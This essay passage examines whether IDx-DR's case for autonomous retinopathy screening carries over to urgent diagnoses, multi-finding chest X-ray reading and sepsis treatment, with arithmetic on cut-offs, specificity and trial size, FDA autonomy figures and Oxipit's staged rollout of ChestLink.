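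**Urgent diagnoses.** The safety argument for IDx-DR depends heavily on having time. When a patient may be having a stroke, a repeat test next year or a backup who can see the patient in three weeks would come too late. Festor and colleagues say that the delay before a person responds has to be acceptable for the application, which in an emergency means having someone available almost immediately. If a hospital needs a specialist on call in case the software fails, it loses part of the advantage of working without one.

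The cut-off would also have to fall. In the earlier example, a missed case was 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, which gave a cut-off of 5%. If a missed case is 999 times as bad, the cut-off is 0.1%. The software would then flag many healthy people, and someone would have to check them quickly. Software that moves suspicious scans to the front of a specialist's queue suits this situation better than software that replaces the specialist.

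A missed emergency may become obvious within hours or days, while missed retinopathy can stay hidden for years. Hospitals monitoring systems that diagnose urgent diseases might therefore learn about serious errors sooner, though those errors would harm patients much more.

A standard that was acceptable for a yearly test can't simply be applied to one that patients take only once. In the best case, two rounds of testing with IDx-DR would miss about 16 of every 1,000 people with the disease, and a one-time test would need a sensitivity of 98.4% to match that. A second round helps less in practice, so the required sensitivity would be somewhere between IDx-DR's 87.4% and 98.4%.

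IDx-DR checks for one disease chosen in advance. Reading a chest X-ray is more open-ended, because the doctor has to consider many possible problems, including ones that nobody mentioned when ordering it. Suppose that software checks for 20 unrelated findings, each with a specificity of 90%. If the errors are independent, only about 12% of healthy people will test negative for all 20. Even at 99% specificity for each finding, about 18% will have at least one false alarm. IDx-DR's specificity is good enough for a single disease, but the same specificity for each finding on a long list would produce too many false alarms.

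Testing would be harder too. The IDx-DR analysis included 198 people with mtmDR. To find as many people with a condition that affects 0.5% of patients, researchers would have to enroll about 39,600 people, unless they deliberately looked for cases. They would need to do something similar for every rare finding, and the findings they tested might still not include the disease that a particular patient has.

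Treatment decisions are even further removed from screening. Festor and colleagues discuss software that recommends fluids and drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis treatment has no agreed gold standard, and its goals can conflict. Extra fluid, for example, may help the heart now but harm the kidneys later. The effects appear over minutes, days or weeks, so researchers can't score each decision against an expert's grade as they did with retinal photographs. Success in retinopathy screening provides almost no evidence about whether such software would be safe.

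IDx-DR doesn't seem to have started a general move toward autonomous decisions either. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* examined 104 devices that the FDA authorized between May 2021 and April 2023 and found that 21% made decisions on their own. The share was 29% (14 of 49) in the earlier Macquarie analysis, which ended in February 2020. The drop could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of a rise.

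Developers can also automate only the easier cases. ChestLink, a European system for chest X-rays, is designed to report some images without a radiologist. Its maker, Oxipit, introduces it in stages, according to Wellnhofer. The company first tests it on a hospital's old images to see which part of the work it can automate. Radiologists and company staff then check its reports on new patients before it can report alone. By 2022, it had processed more than 500,000 images under supervision at pilot sites.

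This approach allows autonomous software to handle part of a field that is too broad for it to handle as a whole. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) discusses a similar proposal by Leibig and colleagues, in which software reports the images it classifies as normal with high confidence and sends the rest to clinicians. If a clinician misses a lesion that the software detected with high confidence, the software displays a warning. The paper argues that confidence alone is a poor basis for dividing the work because the patient's clinical situation also matters.

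A normal-looking X-ray may be reassuring in a routine check but much less so in someone coughing up blood. IDx-DR's label already makes a rough distinction of this kind by excluding patients with symptoms. In a field with more varied patients, the rules about which patients are suitable for the software would have to be far more detailed, and someone would still have to apply them.
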